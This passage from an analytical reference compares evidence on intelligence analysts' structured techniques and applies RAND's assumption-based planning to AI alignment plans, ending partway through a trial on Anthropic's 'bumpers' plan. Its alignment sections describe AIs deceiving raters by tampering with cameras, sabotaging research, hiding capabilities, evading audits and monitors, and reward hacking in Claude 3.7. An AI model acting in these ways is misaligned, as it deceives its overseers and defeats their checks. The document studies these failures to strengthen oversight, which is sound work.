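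RAND did test the method on a different question, whether assumption-based planning could help groups that disagree sharply to debate counterterrorism strategies more systematically. *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies* (Aaron, Trujillo and colleagues, 2008) describes two sets of workshops on this. The researchers chose terrorism because strong emotions and deep uncertainty make it hard for both experts and the public to compare strategies. Dewar was again a coauthor.

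Judging a method by the quality of debate is more practical than waiting decades for a strategy to succeed or fail, because researchers can observe a debate in an afternoon. But debate quality measures how well people argue about the assumptions in front of them, not whether they find an assumption that both sides share.

### A count of intelligence papers

Intelligence agencies produce thousands of papers, so a reviewer can at least count how often analysts use structured techniques. Artner and colleagues interviewed managers, analysts and methodologists in 2014 and found that none of the interviewees' agencies routinely kept such a count or measured what the techniques contributed. The researchers therefore read a small sample of papers themselves. The last row of the table adds up their three groups.

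| Papers | Number read | Used a technique | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA intelligence assessments, two weeks of July 2014 | 29 | 6 | Scenarios (3), key assumptions check (1), competing teams (1), warning signs (1) |
| National Intelligence Council papers, July 2014 | 14 | 4 | Scenarios (2), "what if" exercise (1), warning signs (1) |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers on four subjects, 2013 | 20 | 8 | Scenarios (5), brainstorming (1), warning signs (1), historical analogies (1) |
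| Total | 63 | 18 | |

About 29 per cent of the papers used any technique, and in two of the council's four it appeared only in a box or an appendix. The share across all intelligence papers was probably lower. Artner and colleagues chose the CIA's assessments because the agency was thought to put particular weight on these techniques, and because analysts seemed most likely to use them in longer papers. Some analysts may have used a technique without mentioning it, but the reviewers thought this unlikely in most of the CIA papers, because nearly all of them included a note on how the analysts designed the research.

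Only one of the 63 papers was built around a key assumptions check. It identified four assumptions beneath a widely shared judgment. For each, it gave the evidence on both sides, what was unknown, what would follow if the assumption was wrong, and any signs that it had once been true but no longer was. An appendix gave the writers' confidence in each assumption, any dissenting views, and how critical the assumption was to the conclusion. This approach is close to RAND's tests for load-bearing and vulnerable assumptions, and it goes further than the four steps in the CIA's primer. The reviewers thought the analysis was effective but better suited to specialists than to a senior official who wants one prediction.

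The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the American intelligence agencies, often listed key assumptions at the start of a paper without offering alternatives, so writing an assumption down evidently does not make analysts question it. One of its memos relied on a crucial assumption that the reviewers considered open to challenge. They thought the memo would have been better if it had explicitly checked the assumption and briefly discussed what would follow if it was wrong.

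Papers that did not use techniques mostly gave a single forecast in which current trends continued, and many did not state the assumptions behind it. A few of the council's papers briefly mentioned other outcomes. Papers that used techniques covered a wider range of outcomes and were generally better at separating assumptions from judgments and setting out their logic. But most of the scenario papers in the 2013 group did not explain how the analysts arrived at their scenarios, and the warning signs were sometimes too vague to detect.

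Part of this difference is true almost by definition, because analysts who write three scenarios will discuss three outcomes. The wider range confirms only that they did the exercise. The reviewers could tell which papers used techniques, and analysts may have picked those techniques for subjects where several outcomes were plainly possible. Artner and colleagues did not check whether the papers were accurate, and they present their review as a pilot for a possible larger one. The papers are more than ten years old, so the proportions may have changed.

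### Analysts who never use them

Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, is better evidence on who uses the techniques because he asked the analysts themselves. A third of the 80 analysts he surveyed at one American agency reported never using structured techniques, although a 2004 law required agencies to use them.

Analysts trained in analysis were more likely to use the techniques. The association was fairly strong, at 0.41 on a scale (Cramér's V) where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Training was less strongly associated with thinking the techniques valuable, at 0.23. Training may have persuaded people, or analysts who already liked the techniques may have sought it out, and a single survey can't show which.

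Coulthart found no significant relation between time pressure and use of the techniques. This is surprising, because nearly everyone Artner and colleagues interviewed said that many analysts consider the techniques too time-consuming. It is also evidence against the idea that the CIA failed to test its assumptions about India in 1998 because it lacked time. Still, a survey of 80 people could miss a modest effect, especially if almost everyone surveyed was in a hurry and time pressure therefore varied little. People may also say they are too busy for a technique when they don't think much of it.

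### Experiments on accuracy

Few researchers had tested whether these techniques lead analysts to better answers when Artner and colleagues looked for experiments, and the results they found were mixed:

- In 2000 the Joint Military Intelligence College published two experiments with analysts at military intelligence centres. Structured testing of hypotheses markedly improved accuracy in one and had little effect in the other.
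- In 2004 the Mitre Corporation tested analysis of competing hypotheses, a method for weighing rival explanations. It reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but only in people with no professional background in intelligence.
- In 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock described two experiments in which writing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate.

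Coulthart came to a more favourable view after systematically reviewing the research on 12 core techniques. Devil's advocacy, analysis of competing hypotheses and brainstorming were the only three with moderate to strong evidence behind them. He also concluded that people are less creative when they collaborate face to face, and that weighing evidence seems to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis. His experiment with 21 graduate students supported both conclusions, but that is a very small sample on which to base advice to an intelligence agency.

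Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, dispute the favourable verdict on analysis of competing hypotheses. They tested it on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. Half of them, chosen at random, learned the technique and had to use it. The others did the same task in their own way and received the training afterwards.

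An analyst using the technique draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and rates how consistent each piece is with each hypothesis, from −2 to 2. The analyst then adds up only the negative ratings. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks as the most likely, however much evidence supports the others. If hypothesis A has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and B has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, then B ranks as more likely, although almost nothing supports it.

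The analysts had to judge which of four tribes a detained man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the region's population, how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe, and which of the 12 the man had. The researchers calculated the correct probabilities with Bayes' theorem, treating the characteristics as independent within each tribe. The probabilities were 8, 15, 46 and 31 per cent.

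| Measure | Own approach | Competing hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.54 | 1.77 |
| Average error in each probability | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of the tribes | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Correlation between how useful analysts thought each characteristic was and how useful it actually was | 0.17 | 0.68 |

Analysts who used the technique were much better at recognising which evidence was useful, but their probability estimates were no better. Their average error was slightly larger than the other group's, though the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a small benefit to a fairly serious loss of accuracy. Both groups did poorly. Probabilities drawn at random would have given an average error of 0.33.

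Mandel and colleagues reduced the errors more effectively with arithmetic. If an analyst answers 30, 30, 60 and 30 per cent, the answers add up to 150, so dividing each by 1.5 gives 20, 20, 40 and 20. This lowers the average error from 13 percentage points to 8.5 without any new information about the detainee. A similar correction reduced the real analysts' average error by 35 per cent. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts increased the reduction to 61 per cent, and averaging the answers of just three achieved most of that further gain.

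Some of that gain has little to do with the analysts' judgment, because averaging reduced the error of random numbers by a similar amount. But averaging improved the ranking of the tribes only when the numbers came from analysts.

We can learn little from this experiment about finding hidden premises, because the analysts only had to weigh evidence within assumptions the researchers gave them. The researchers named all four tribes, supplied every relevant figure, and told the analysts that a truth serum had made the detainee's answers reliable. The result is still a reason to doubt one popular technique, and it shows that a technique can look sensible, and even improve one part of an analyst's reasoning, without improving the answer.

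### Opposite errors and added noise

Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock made a broader criticism in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (2018). They argue that the designers of these techniques tend to guard against one bias and ignore its opposite. For example, a technique that makes people doubt their conclusions will help an overconfident analyst but harm an underconfident one.

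Whether overconfidence or underconfidence is more common seems to depend on who is judging. The National Research Council reports that experts who receive no orderly feedback commonly become overconfident. But in research that Mandel and colleagues cite, intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident, and making their probabilities more extreme removed much of the error. If such analysts check their assumptions and find several new reasons for doubt, they may lower a probability that was already too low. A premortem raises the same concern because it reliably lowers confidence. An organisation could score its past forecasts to learn which way its people err before it chooses a remedy.

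Chang and colleagues also argue that the techniques add noise, meaning random variation between people's judgments. Dividing a task into steps can make reasoning look more objective, but an analyst has to make a judgment at every step, and the errors can accumulate. Mandel and colleagues give an example. Three analysts agree that five pieces of evidence are mildly inconsistent with hypothesis A, and that three are more strongly inconsistent with hypothesis B. Each gives A five ratings of −1, for a total of −5. They differ only in how readily they use −2. One rates B at −2 three times, for a total of −6. Another uses −2 twice and −1 once, for −5, and the last uses −1 each time, for −3. One analyst therefore prefers A, one is undecided and one prefers B, although they all read the evidence in the same way. (The published paper states the two preferences the wrong way round, but its point survives.)

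RAND's planners could face the same problem when they rank assumptions by risk, since two people who agree about an assumption may mean different things by "very likely to fail". They also have to watch for the unpacking effect, in which people tend to give the separate parts of an event a larger total probability than the event as a whole. This effect explains why the British analysts' probabilities added up to so much more than 1.

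For example, there were five ways the Army might have stopped keeping large forces in Europe. A planner who gives each a 15 per cent chance implies a total of up to 75 per cent, but might say 30 per cent if asked directly how likely the Army was to leave. RAND's advice to record every plausible way an assumption could fail is sound for finding failures, but a planner who wants a probability should estimate the overall chance separately and then adjust the parts to fit it.

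### The case for the techniques

Defenders of the techniques rely largely on what Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, who wrote a standard textbook on them, call face validity. They consider a technique valid on its face if it was designed to counter a proven weakness in human thinking and appears to succeed. This is a reasonable way to choose which techniques to try, but it is weaker evidence that they work, as the National Research Council shows with examples from medicine. Doctors had long used right-heart catheterisation, a seemingly sensible procedure in which a tube is passed into the heart to take measurements, before a rigorous study found that it was associated with higher death rates.

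Heuer and Pherson have a better reply to Tetlock's experiments. They point out that American agencies use scenarios to describe several futures officials might face, not to predict which one will happen. Artner and colleagues compare this kind of analyst to a football scout, who helps a coach prepare for an opponent and isn't expected to name the winner. This defense is fair, and it suits assumption-based planning well, because RAND's planners never claimed to know which assumption would fail. But defenders of scenarios then need to show that officials who read them prepared better, and Artner and colleagues list no experiment that measured this.

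They also object that experimenters have mostly tested individuals, although the techniques are meant to structure group work. The British analysts worked alone, and a colleague might have asked why their probabilities added up to 177 per cent. But Coulthart's finding that people are less creative face to face suggests that groups could do some steps worse than individuals, particularly listing hypotheses or assumptions.

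Another complaint is that the tribe exercise was too simple, since working analysts have unreliable evidence and don't know all the possible explanations. Mandel and colleagues accept that it was unrealistic but see no compelling reason why a technique that failed on an easy problem should succeed on a hard one. I find this only partly convincing, because the technique begins by having analysts list every hypothesis they can think of. That may well be its most useful step, and the experiment skipped it by supplying the hypotheses.

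Supporters often add that agencies have nothing to lose by using the techniques, because the alternative is unaided intuition. Mandel and colleagues have repeatedly heard this from professionals who teach the techniques. But in their own study, analysts who relied on intuition did not do significantly worse than those who used the techniques, and agencies have other options, such as averaging several analysts' estimates. Mandel and colleagues also cite a study of a classified prediction market in which American analysts bet on future events. The market's forecasts were substantially more accurate than those that agencies reached on the same questions by conventional analysis.

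Planners can also take the outside view, ignoring a plan's details and asking how often similar plans have succeeded. The National Research Council reports that this generally produces better predictions than thinking through the plan's obstacles. It also allows for premises that nobody has noticed, because the record includes failures that surprised the planners. If half of all comparable factory rebuildings went badly over budget, the managers should doubt their own budget even if every assumption on their list looks sound. They can't tell from the success rate which assumption to worry about, though, so they would still need a method for finding it.

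### No controlled test of the key assumptions check

These evaluations describe no controlled test of the key assumptions check. Artner and colleagues list none, and the check is not among the three techniques for which Coulthart found good evidence. Agencies have therefore taught one of their most common techniques mainly because it seems sound and because of their own experience with it. Experiments on analysis of competing hypotheses cannot substitute for a test of the check, because analysts use that technique to choose between explanations, not to question the assumptions behind one.

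A useful test would resemble the torpedo experiment on premortems. Researchers would disguise past cases in which a judgment failed because of one false premise, and randomly assign analysts to do either the check or an ordinary review of the same length. They would then count how many in each group found the premise. They would also need cases in which the judgment was sound, to see how often the check made people reject a good assumption.

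The test would have to be fairly large, even to detect an impressive improvement. Suppose 30 per cent of analysts find the premise in an ordinary review and 50 per cent find it with the check. Researchers would need about 93 analysts in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. With 25 in each, as in the British experiment, the chance would be about 30 per cent. Agencies train new analysts in large numbers, so they could run such a test by giving half of each class the check a week later than the rest.

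### Whether it is only critical thinking

To some extent, these methods amount to telling people to think critically, since nobody needs special training to ask what would happen if a belief were false. But people who can ask the question often don't. The National Research Council observes that people readily find reasons for an explanation they favour, and can produce reasons against it if someone requires them to.

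Hal Arkes and colleagues tested a way to reduce hindsight bias, the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that one would have predicted it. They had physicians list reasons why each of several diagnoses might have been correct before estimating the probabilities they would have given in advance. This reduced the bias. The physicians already knew how to reason about diagnoses, so the benefit came from having to write the reasons down.

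The complaint is fairer for some instructions than for others. "Challenge each premise", from the CIA's check, leaves nearly everything to the analyst. RAND's instruction to look for actions in a plan that have no stated reason is much more specific, and two people who followed it would probably read the same document similarly. Without that instruction, a careful reader might never think to look for a missing reason, because a plan that only lists actions can seem clear.

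## How alignment researchers look for their own hidden premises

An alignment agenda is a research programme meant to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Many of its premises are hard to test because they concern systems more capable than any that exist, and a researcher who waits for such a system may discover a false premise too late. Alignment researchers have therefore tested many of their premises by argument, using procedures that each cover part of what RAND's planners do.

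### Telling a story in which the algorithm fails

Paul Christiano, an alignment theorist, describes his procedure in *My research methodology* (2021). He calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He is looking for a training algorithm about which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends that way. His procedure is roughly this:

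1. Propose an algorithm for training a useful AI that might stay aligned.
2. Tell a story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned AI, or one that can't compete with AI trained in the ordinary way.
3. Add detail to the story, and drop it if it contradicts itself or the known facts.
4. If the story survives, repair or replace the algorithm and start again.
5. If no story comes to mind, describe the algorithm in more detail, which makes failures easier to find, and eventually build it.

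In Christiano's first example, an AI predicts what a set of cameras would show after each possible plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan it expects them to rate highest. Christiano then imagines that the AI comes to understand the world better than the raters do. It finds a plan that gains influence in ways they can't see, then uses that influence to tamper with the cameras so that they show a scene more pleasing than any real future. The algorithm depended on the assumption that a future is good if it looks good on camera. This assumption is easy to leave unstated because a weak AI gives people little reason to doubt it.

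Researchers could respond by training AI assistants to point out consequences that the raters miss, an approach called iterated amplification. Christiano's next failure story involves facts the cameras don't show, such as what code a computer is running. The AI may predict these using knowledge from a learning process too large to split into pieces that assistants could check. He then considered searching only for models of the world that people can understand. In the failure story for that algorithm, the AI simulates the world atom by atom and never learns how the atoms relate to anything people care about. This story turned out to be impossible because the computer would have to simulate itself in full detail. But a weaker version, in which the AI uses concepts unfamiliar to people, remained possible, so Christiano went back to improving the algorithm.

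RAND's planners also build detailed scenarios around a failure, but they start with an assumption already on their list and use the scenario to prepare a response. Christiano starts from the failure, as a premortem team does, and works back to the assumption. His stories only have to be possible, which is close to RAND's test of vulnerability, except that he sets no planning horizon. This approach suits someone who wants an algorithm that works in every case, but it doesn't help a laboratory decide which failure to prepare for this year.

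When Christiano can't think of another algorithm to try, he may add an assumption about the world that makes alignment possible, and throw out the stories that violate it. One example is the strategy-stealing assumption, roughly that people with aligned AI could copy any strategy that an unaligned AI might use to gain influence. This makes the premise explicit as soon as somebody needs it. RAND's planners would keep the discarded stories, though, because each one describes a way the assumption could fail.

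The method also depends on recognising a failure story when someone raises one. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out in a comment that early critics of iterated amplification had doubted it could translate between two languages using people who each knew only one. Shah thought Christiano's later story about off-camera events mostly stated the same objection more clearly. Christiano replied that he remembered discussing the translation example in about 2016, but had thought then that the learning itself might happen through amplification. That premise kept him from treating the objection as decisive.

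### A map of disputed hypotheses

*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019) is a diagram with notes, meant to help researchers find out what they disagree about. Many of its boxes contain a hypothesis phrased as a question, such as whether current machine learning will scale up to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The notes define AGI as a system that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant mental tasks. Other boxes contain scenarios, problems and research approaches.

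An arrow means that one box gives some reason to favour or disfavour another. The diagram's makers describe the arrows as "flows of evidence or soft relations, not absolute logical implications". Some arrows carry an answer (yes, no or defer) and a reason, and the makers warn readers not to follow an arrow if they disagree with its reason.

To trace an agenda through the map, a researcher finds the approach it belongs to, follows the arrows back to the questions, and writes down how each question must be answered for the agenda to work. The table shows the result, based on the notes, for an agenda whose researchers expect to correct AI systems by trial and error.

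| Question | Answer the agenda needs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Will capabilities jump suddenly, before or after AGI? | No | A jump leaves less opportunity to correct course. |
| Will the first AGI act like a single agent pursuing goals without limit? | Preferably no | Such an agent might deceive its overseers. |
| Will a catastrophic failure be extremely hard to recognise or anticipate? | No | Researchers can't correct an error they don't notice. |
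| Will an AI that tries to help its overseer tend to recover from small errors in its alignment? | Yes | Researchers then don't have to get everything right at the start. |
| Will current machine learning scale up to AGI? | Preferably yes | Lessons from today's systems will then still apply. |

The result resembles the list from the first step of assumption-based planning, but RAND's analysts work backwards from the choices in a particular plan, while a user of the map checks a plan against questions that the field already argues about. Using the map is quicker, and a newcomer who has never considered sudden jumps will come across the question. But it reveals only premises that somebody has already disputed.

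The map's makers left out several important premises because they seemed uncontroversial among AI safety researchers, including that human values are complex and that people will use AI where a mistake could be catastrophic. RAND's planners especially want such firmly held beliefs on the list. The makers also kept only ideas they found plausible and closely related to AI systems working against people. A commenter noted that the map therefore covers accidents but not misuse, and omits non-technical questions such as whether AI researchers will be cautious by default.

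Another reader asked why an arrow ran from goal-directed AI to people being outcompeted economically. One of the makers replied that he couldn't be certain, because a few months had passed and he hadn't written down the reason in detail. He then worked out a plausible one. Dewar described organisations that forget the assumptions behind a successful strategy, and the same thing happened here within months, even though the project's purpose was to record assumptions.

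### Assumptions that are safe in most sciences

*Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (2022), by Adam Shimi of the alignment research company Conjecture, takes a more general approach. It lists six assumptions that scientists and engineers can often make without thinking, and argues that alignment researchers can't. In most cases the difficulty is what Shimi calls strong optimisation, where a system is very good at steering the world towards particular outcomes.

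| Shimi's label | What researchers usually assume | Why it may fail for powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Boundedness | The forces involved have limits, like the load on a bridge. | Nobody knows a useful limit on how far such an AI could change the world. |
| Direct access | They can experiment on the thing itself. | The systems of most concern don't exist yet. |
| Iteration | They can fail and try again, as the Apollo engineers did. | The first failure may be a catastrophe. |
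| Relaxed ergodicity | They can estimate future behaviour by averaging over what could happen now, as with gas in a box. | Strong optimisation makes improbable outcomes probable. |
| Closedness | They can study the thing in isolation. | An AI may exploit details left out of the model, as some hackers exploit a chip's power consumption. |
| Newtonian | An intervention has a straightforward, predictable effect. | An AI may find another way to the same result, as a cancer can adapt when a drug blocks one pathway. |

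A researcher can check which assumptions on the list an agenda depends on. Suppose researchers test a safety technique on today's chatbots and expect the result to hold for much stronger successors. Their agenda depends on relaxed ergodicity, because the successors must behave much like the systems tested, and on closedness, because the test must include everything that matters.

The list serves as a prompt, like the stakeholders in strategic assumption surfacing and testing. Shimi also considers how the failures combine, which RAND mostly left aside. For example, if nobody can put a limit on the damage from a first attempt, researchers can't safely iterate, and so they can't wait for direct access to powerful systems before starting work.

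Shimi's advice on boundedness also covers later steps of RAND's method. Researchers can look for a solution that works without any limit, find a limit that really applies, or enforce one on the AI's capabilities, which RAND would call a shaping action. He warns against assuming a limit merely because it makes the problem easier.

One commenter found the word "assumptions" confusing because it wasn't clear who was making them. Shimi calls them "my current list", which makes them sound like his own beliefs, though he thinks they are likely to fail. The commenter proposed calling them challenges for alignment research and reversing the labels, so that "boundedness" became "unboundedness". This would show readers at once what worried Shimi, but it would also present as settled something he wanted people to debate. The commenter's question about who is making the assumptions is still fair, because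 boundedness is an assumption of an agenda only if the agenda depends on it, and a researcher has to read the agenda to find out whether it does.

Commenters also disliked the label "Newtonian", which one associated with rationalism and reductionism. Shimi had already admitted in a footnote that this name fitted least well. Suggested replacements included "thermodynamic" and "predictable dynamics". The choice of label matters because two researchers who understand a label differently will check their agendas for different things.

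### Several routes instead of one

Michael Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, is more concerned with how many assumptions a plan needs at once. Writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, he criticises "depth-first" plans, which consist of a chain of steps that each depend on a condition. His example is Google DeepMind's safety plan, which Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. (The lead author is the Shah who questioned Christiano.) Dickens considers it the best plan from any leading AI company, but finds at least eight conditions in it:

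- AI capabilities improve fairly predictably, without unexpectedly large jumps.
- Once stronger capabilities appear, there is time to work out safeguards.
- Somebody can tell what level of capability is dangerous.
- Tests reveal dangerous capabilities if a system has them.
- Google can align the AI that helps with alignment research, or can easily spot its misalignment, or doesn't need it to be aligned.
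- Google spends enough of its computing power on alignment research, when other uses might pay better.
- An AI able to solve alignment does not itself threaten humanity's existence.
- An AI short of superintelligence can, in principle, solve alignment.

Dickens argues that even if each condition is probably true, it is much less likely that all of them are. He gives no figures, but if the eight conditions are independent and each has a 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all eight hold is 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it is 17 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance that all eight hold, each would need a chance of almost 99 per cent.

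The conditions are probably not independent, though. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that progress is predictable, and that Google has enough time in 90 per cent of those cases but only 40 per cent of the others. Each condition then has an 80 per cent chance of holding. Multiplying these chances gives 64 per cent, but the chance that both hold is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. With eight conditions at 90 per cent each, the chance that all hold could be anywhere from 20 per cent, if no two ever fail together, to 90 per cent, if they always do. Dickens acknowledges in a footnote that the joint probability matters, not the number of conditions.

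He also goes too far in writing that the whole plan fails if any one condition does. Google might be too cautious in judging which capabilities are dangerous, which would cost it money without making anyone less safe. Planners would have to suppose each condition false, as RAND does, and consider in which direction it fails.

Dickens recommends "breadth-first" plans, which combine several actions that depend on different conditions, so that one can succeed where the others fail. If three routes each have a 60 per cent chance of working and are independent, the chance that at least one works is 94 per cent. If they all fail in the same circumstances, it is only 60 per cent. Wrongly assuming independence therefore tends to make a set of backups look better than it is, and a chain of steps that must all succeed look worse.

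Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how large the error can be when safeguards are assumed to fail independently. They imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always coincide, it is one in ten. The true figure would usually lie between the two, but a 1 per cent chance of something that defeats all ten at once would be enough to put the chance of total failure at about one in a hundred.

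Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might make them fail, to see which techniques share weaknesses. This amounts to running RAND's negation test on several techniques at once. One widely used technique trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, another replaces those ratings with an AI's, and a newer one has a weaker system supervise a stronger one. These three share almost all their failure conditions, so a company that used them all would have less protection than it appeared to. Six of the seven techniques depend on models safely applying what they learn in alignment training to new situations.

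Some pairs of techniques do better. For example, one technique has two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, and another directly alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. In Dung and Mai's table, at least one of the two withstands each condition except unsafe generalisation. Nobody yet knows whether the two would work together, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Their table also contradicts their text at least once. It lists iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception and collusion between AI systems, but the text describes it as possibly prone to both.

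Dickens's extra routes are what RAND calls hedging actions, but on a larger scale. RAND keeps one main plan and adds precautions for the assumptions that most need them, while Dickens wants alternative plans for when the main one fails. A laboratory that pursued several plans would have to divide its researchers and computing power among them, so it would still need a way to decide which to start now.

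### Formal exercises by laboratories and institutes

No laboratory or institute appears to have published a formal exercise comparable to all five of RAND's steps on its own alignment agenda. Google DeepMind has come closest, with a paper in which Shah and colleagues state five core assumptions, give evidence for each, and explain how the assumption affects their approach.

| Assumption | What DeepMind does because of it |
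|---|---|
| Developers will go on building AI by scaling up computation, data and learning. | Designs safeguards for systems of this kind |
| AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level. | Uses AI to help people supervise AI |
| Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible. | Prefers safeguards that it can add quickly |
| AI that does research could greatly accelerate progress. | Expects to hand more safety work to AI |
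| Capabilities grow fairly smoothly with computation, data and research effort. | Tests and corrects its approach as capabilities grow |

Shah and colleagues assume that developers will keep the current approach. They name two developments that would prove this assumption false, and look at the evidence up to 2030. Progress might stall, in which case the plan would fail "relatively gracefully", because there would be less danger to guard against. Or a new approach might replace the current one, and they would have to fundamentally reconsider the plan. This closely resembles RAND's test of vulnerability, with a time horizon and a separate consequence for each way the assumption could fail. But being ready to reconsider is not yet a hedge, because a hedge is an action taken now.

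They set aside the risk that an AI's goals will drift as it learns during use, partly because AI systems seemed to lag far behind people at learning new skills quickly. They cite ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, as evidence, and they advise continued monitoring. Leading AI models now solve most of the puzzles in its first version. This removes one of the reasons for setting the risk aside, though it doesn't show that goals will drift.

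All five assumptions are about how AI will develop, not how Google will behave. Dickens, an outsider, noticed that the plan needs Google to devote enough computing power to alignment research. A company's own staff may find that assumption awkward to write down, or may take it for granted.

The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) chooses research by starting from a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, and breaking it down into assumptions, evidence to collect and methods to develop. Jacob Pfau, a member of the team, explains this approach in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*. AISI's research agenda sketches such a case for training by debate, with four key claims that a developer would have to defend. The team works backwards from a conclusion, much as RAND's analysts work backwards from a choice, which gives researchers a list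 of premises to test before anyone relies on the system.

Elsewhere the premises are stated less completely or are harder to find. Anthropic's published "bumpers" plan names a key hypothesis it relies on. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists OpenAI's public alignment agenda as "None", though it notes that Boaz Barak offers his personal views. Outsiders looking for OpenAI's assumptions would have to start from those views and from what the company does.

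## Assumption-based planning applied to one alignment plan

Anthropic's "bumpers" plan is a good subject for a trial of RAND's five steps because it is short and public, and its author is unusually open about what it depends on. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* also lists it among the documents in the company's public alignment agenda. The trial is this reference's own, and Anthropic and RAND took no part in it. Nobody has checked the results with the plan's author, so another reader would probably judge some assumptions differently.

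### What the plan proposes

In *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Samuel Bowman, who tests Anthropic's models for misalignment, argues that developers who can't reliably produce an aligned AI can still catch a misaligned one and correct it. The title refers to the bumpers that bowling alleys put along the gutters so that beginners who can't aim still hit some pins.

The plan is for early AGI, meaning systems about as capable as human experts in at least some key fields. Companies will want such systems to do much of their AI research, including alignment research. A misaligned system could sabotage that work or hide what it can do. The developers therefore proceed as follows:

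1. They take a model already trained on a large body of data and fine-tune it, which means training it further, to be helpful, harmless and honest.
2. At several points they audit the model with many methods at once. Some audits test its behaviour, and others examine its internal workings.
3. If an audit turns up a warning sign, they look quickly for the approximate cause, such as a badly designed reward.
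4. They rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary, change it and try again.
5. They repeat this until the model appears well aligned. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans and try to explain why alignment seems so hard.
6. They release the model, inside the company and outside, and go on monitoring it. A serious warning sign sends them back to step 3.

Bowman doesn't think any one check is reliable enough, but he expects half a dozen good ones to catch any potentially catastrophic misalignment in an early AGI. To get past them all, a model would have to plan harm without showing signs of it in its written reasoning or internal workings. It would also have to tell real opportunities to cause harm from staged ones while people regularly inspected samples of its work.

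Developers who follow the plan largely give up on proving from principles that a system is safe. Bowman accepts this because he doubts that anyone will understand alignment well enough in time.

He writes that the opinions in the essay are his own, but also that the approach had already motivated major parts of Anthropic's safety research. Anthropic's index of its Alignment Science blog listed no revised version in early August 2026, so the exercise uses the April 2025 text.

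### Step 1: listing the assumptions

Bowman names four claims that support his case, but only two of them have to be true for the plan to work. Developers must be able to detect dangerous misalignment in time, and existing training methods must be able to align an early AGI adequately. The other two claims are that alignment is not trivially easy and that theorists will not soon be able to predict whether an attempt at it will succeed. It would be good news if either were false, and developers would only have put more work into bumpers than they needed to.

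An author defending a proposal naturally explains why people should choose it, so a reader looking for what could make it fail has to search the rest of the essay too. The table lists eight assumptions and the words each comes from.

| Short name | Assumption | Words in the essay | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Some known technique will expose a dangerously misaligned model before it does irreversible harm. | "Detection of misalignment seems tractable" | Explicit |
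| Independence | The checks do not all fail for the same reason. | "many largely-independent lines of defense" | Implicit |
| Improvement | A model that passes after retraining has improved, and has not merely learned to pass. | "if it converges, the resulting model is very likely to be aligned" | Explicit |
| Convergence | A few rounds of retraining are enough. | "after a reasonably small number of iterations" | Explicit |
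| Stopping | The developer holds a model back when a check fails. | "We rewind our finetuning process as far as is needed" | Implicit |
| Containment | A model does no serious harm while it is still in training or testing. | "We then begin rolling out the system in earnest" | Implicit |
| Near-human ability | The model is not far beyond human experts. | "it is not substantially superhuman" | Explicit |
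| Readable reasoning | A model can't do much of its planning out of sight. | "If recent trends in model design continue" | Explicit |

Independence is a borderline case. Bowman writes that developers would "aim" to build largely independent defences, but the plan also requires that such defences exist and that developers can tell when they have them.

Bowman describes stopping as a series of things "we" do, so a reader can easily miss that the plan depends on the company doing them even when a release is due and a competitor is ahead. He does state a related condition, that competitors and regulators must leave developers enough time, but a company could have the time and still decide not to use it. The premise about computing power that Dickens found in Google DeepMind's plan is similar, since it also concerns the developer's own conduct.

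The essay includes a small precedent. Anthropic's tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found signs of reward hacking on coding tasks, which means getting the reward without doing the task properly. The company only partly fixed this, and released the model because it judged that worthwhile on balance. The decision may well have been sensible for a fault of that kind. But it means that "stop when a check fails" is in practice "stop when a check fails badly enough", and somebody has to judge what is bad enough.

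The containment assumption came from asking why an action happens when it does. Bowman describes developers putting monitoring in place after deployment. That order makes sense if a model can't do much damage before then, but Bowman gives no reason to think so. A model in testing may already have tools, computer access and tasks to carry out.

### Step 2: applying both tests over two years

The horizon for this exercise is two years, from October 2026 to October 2028. In 2025 Bowman thought it plausible that developers were within a couple of years of models that could automate much of AI research. In its safety roadmap, revised in July 2026, Anthropic still says that powerful AI may be developed in the next one to two years.

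| Assumption | What follows if it is false | What could overturn it by October 2028 | Load-bearing? | Vulnerable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Developers don't know there is anything to correct. | Models become good at concealing their aims. | Yes | Yes |
| Independence | Six checks protect little better than one. | One training mistake weakens several checks. | Yes | Yes |
| Improvement | A misaligned model goes out with a clean record. | Descriptions of the tests get into training data. | Yes | Yes |
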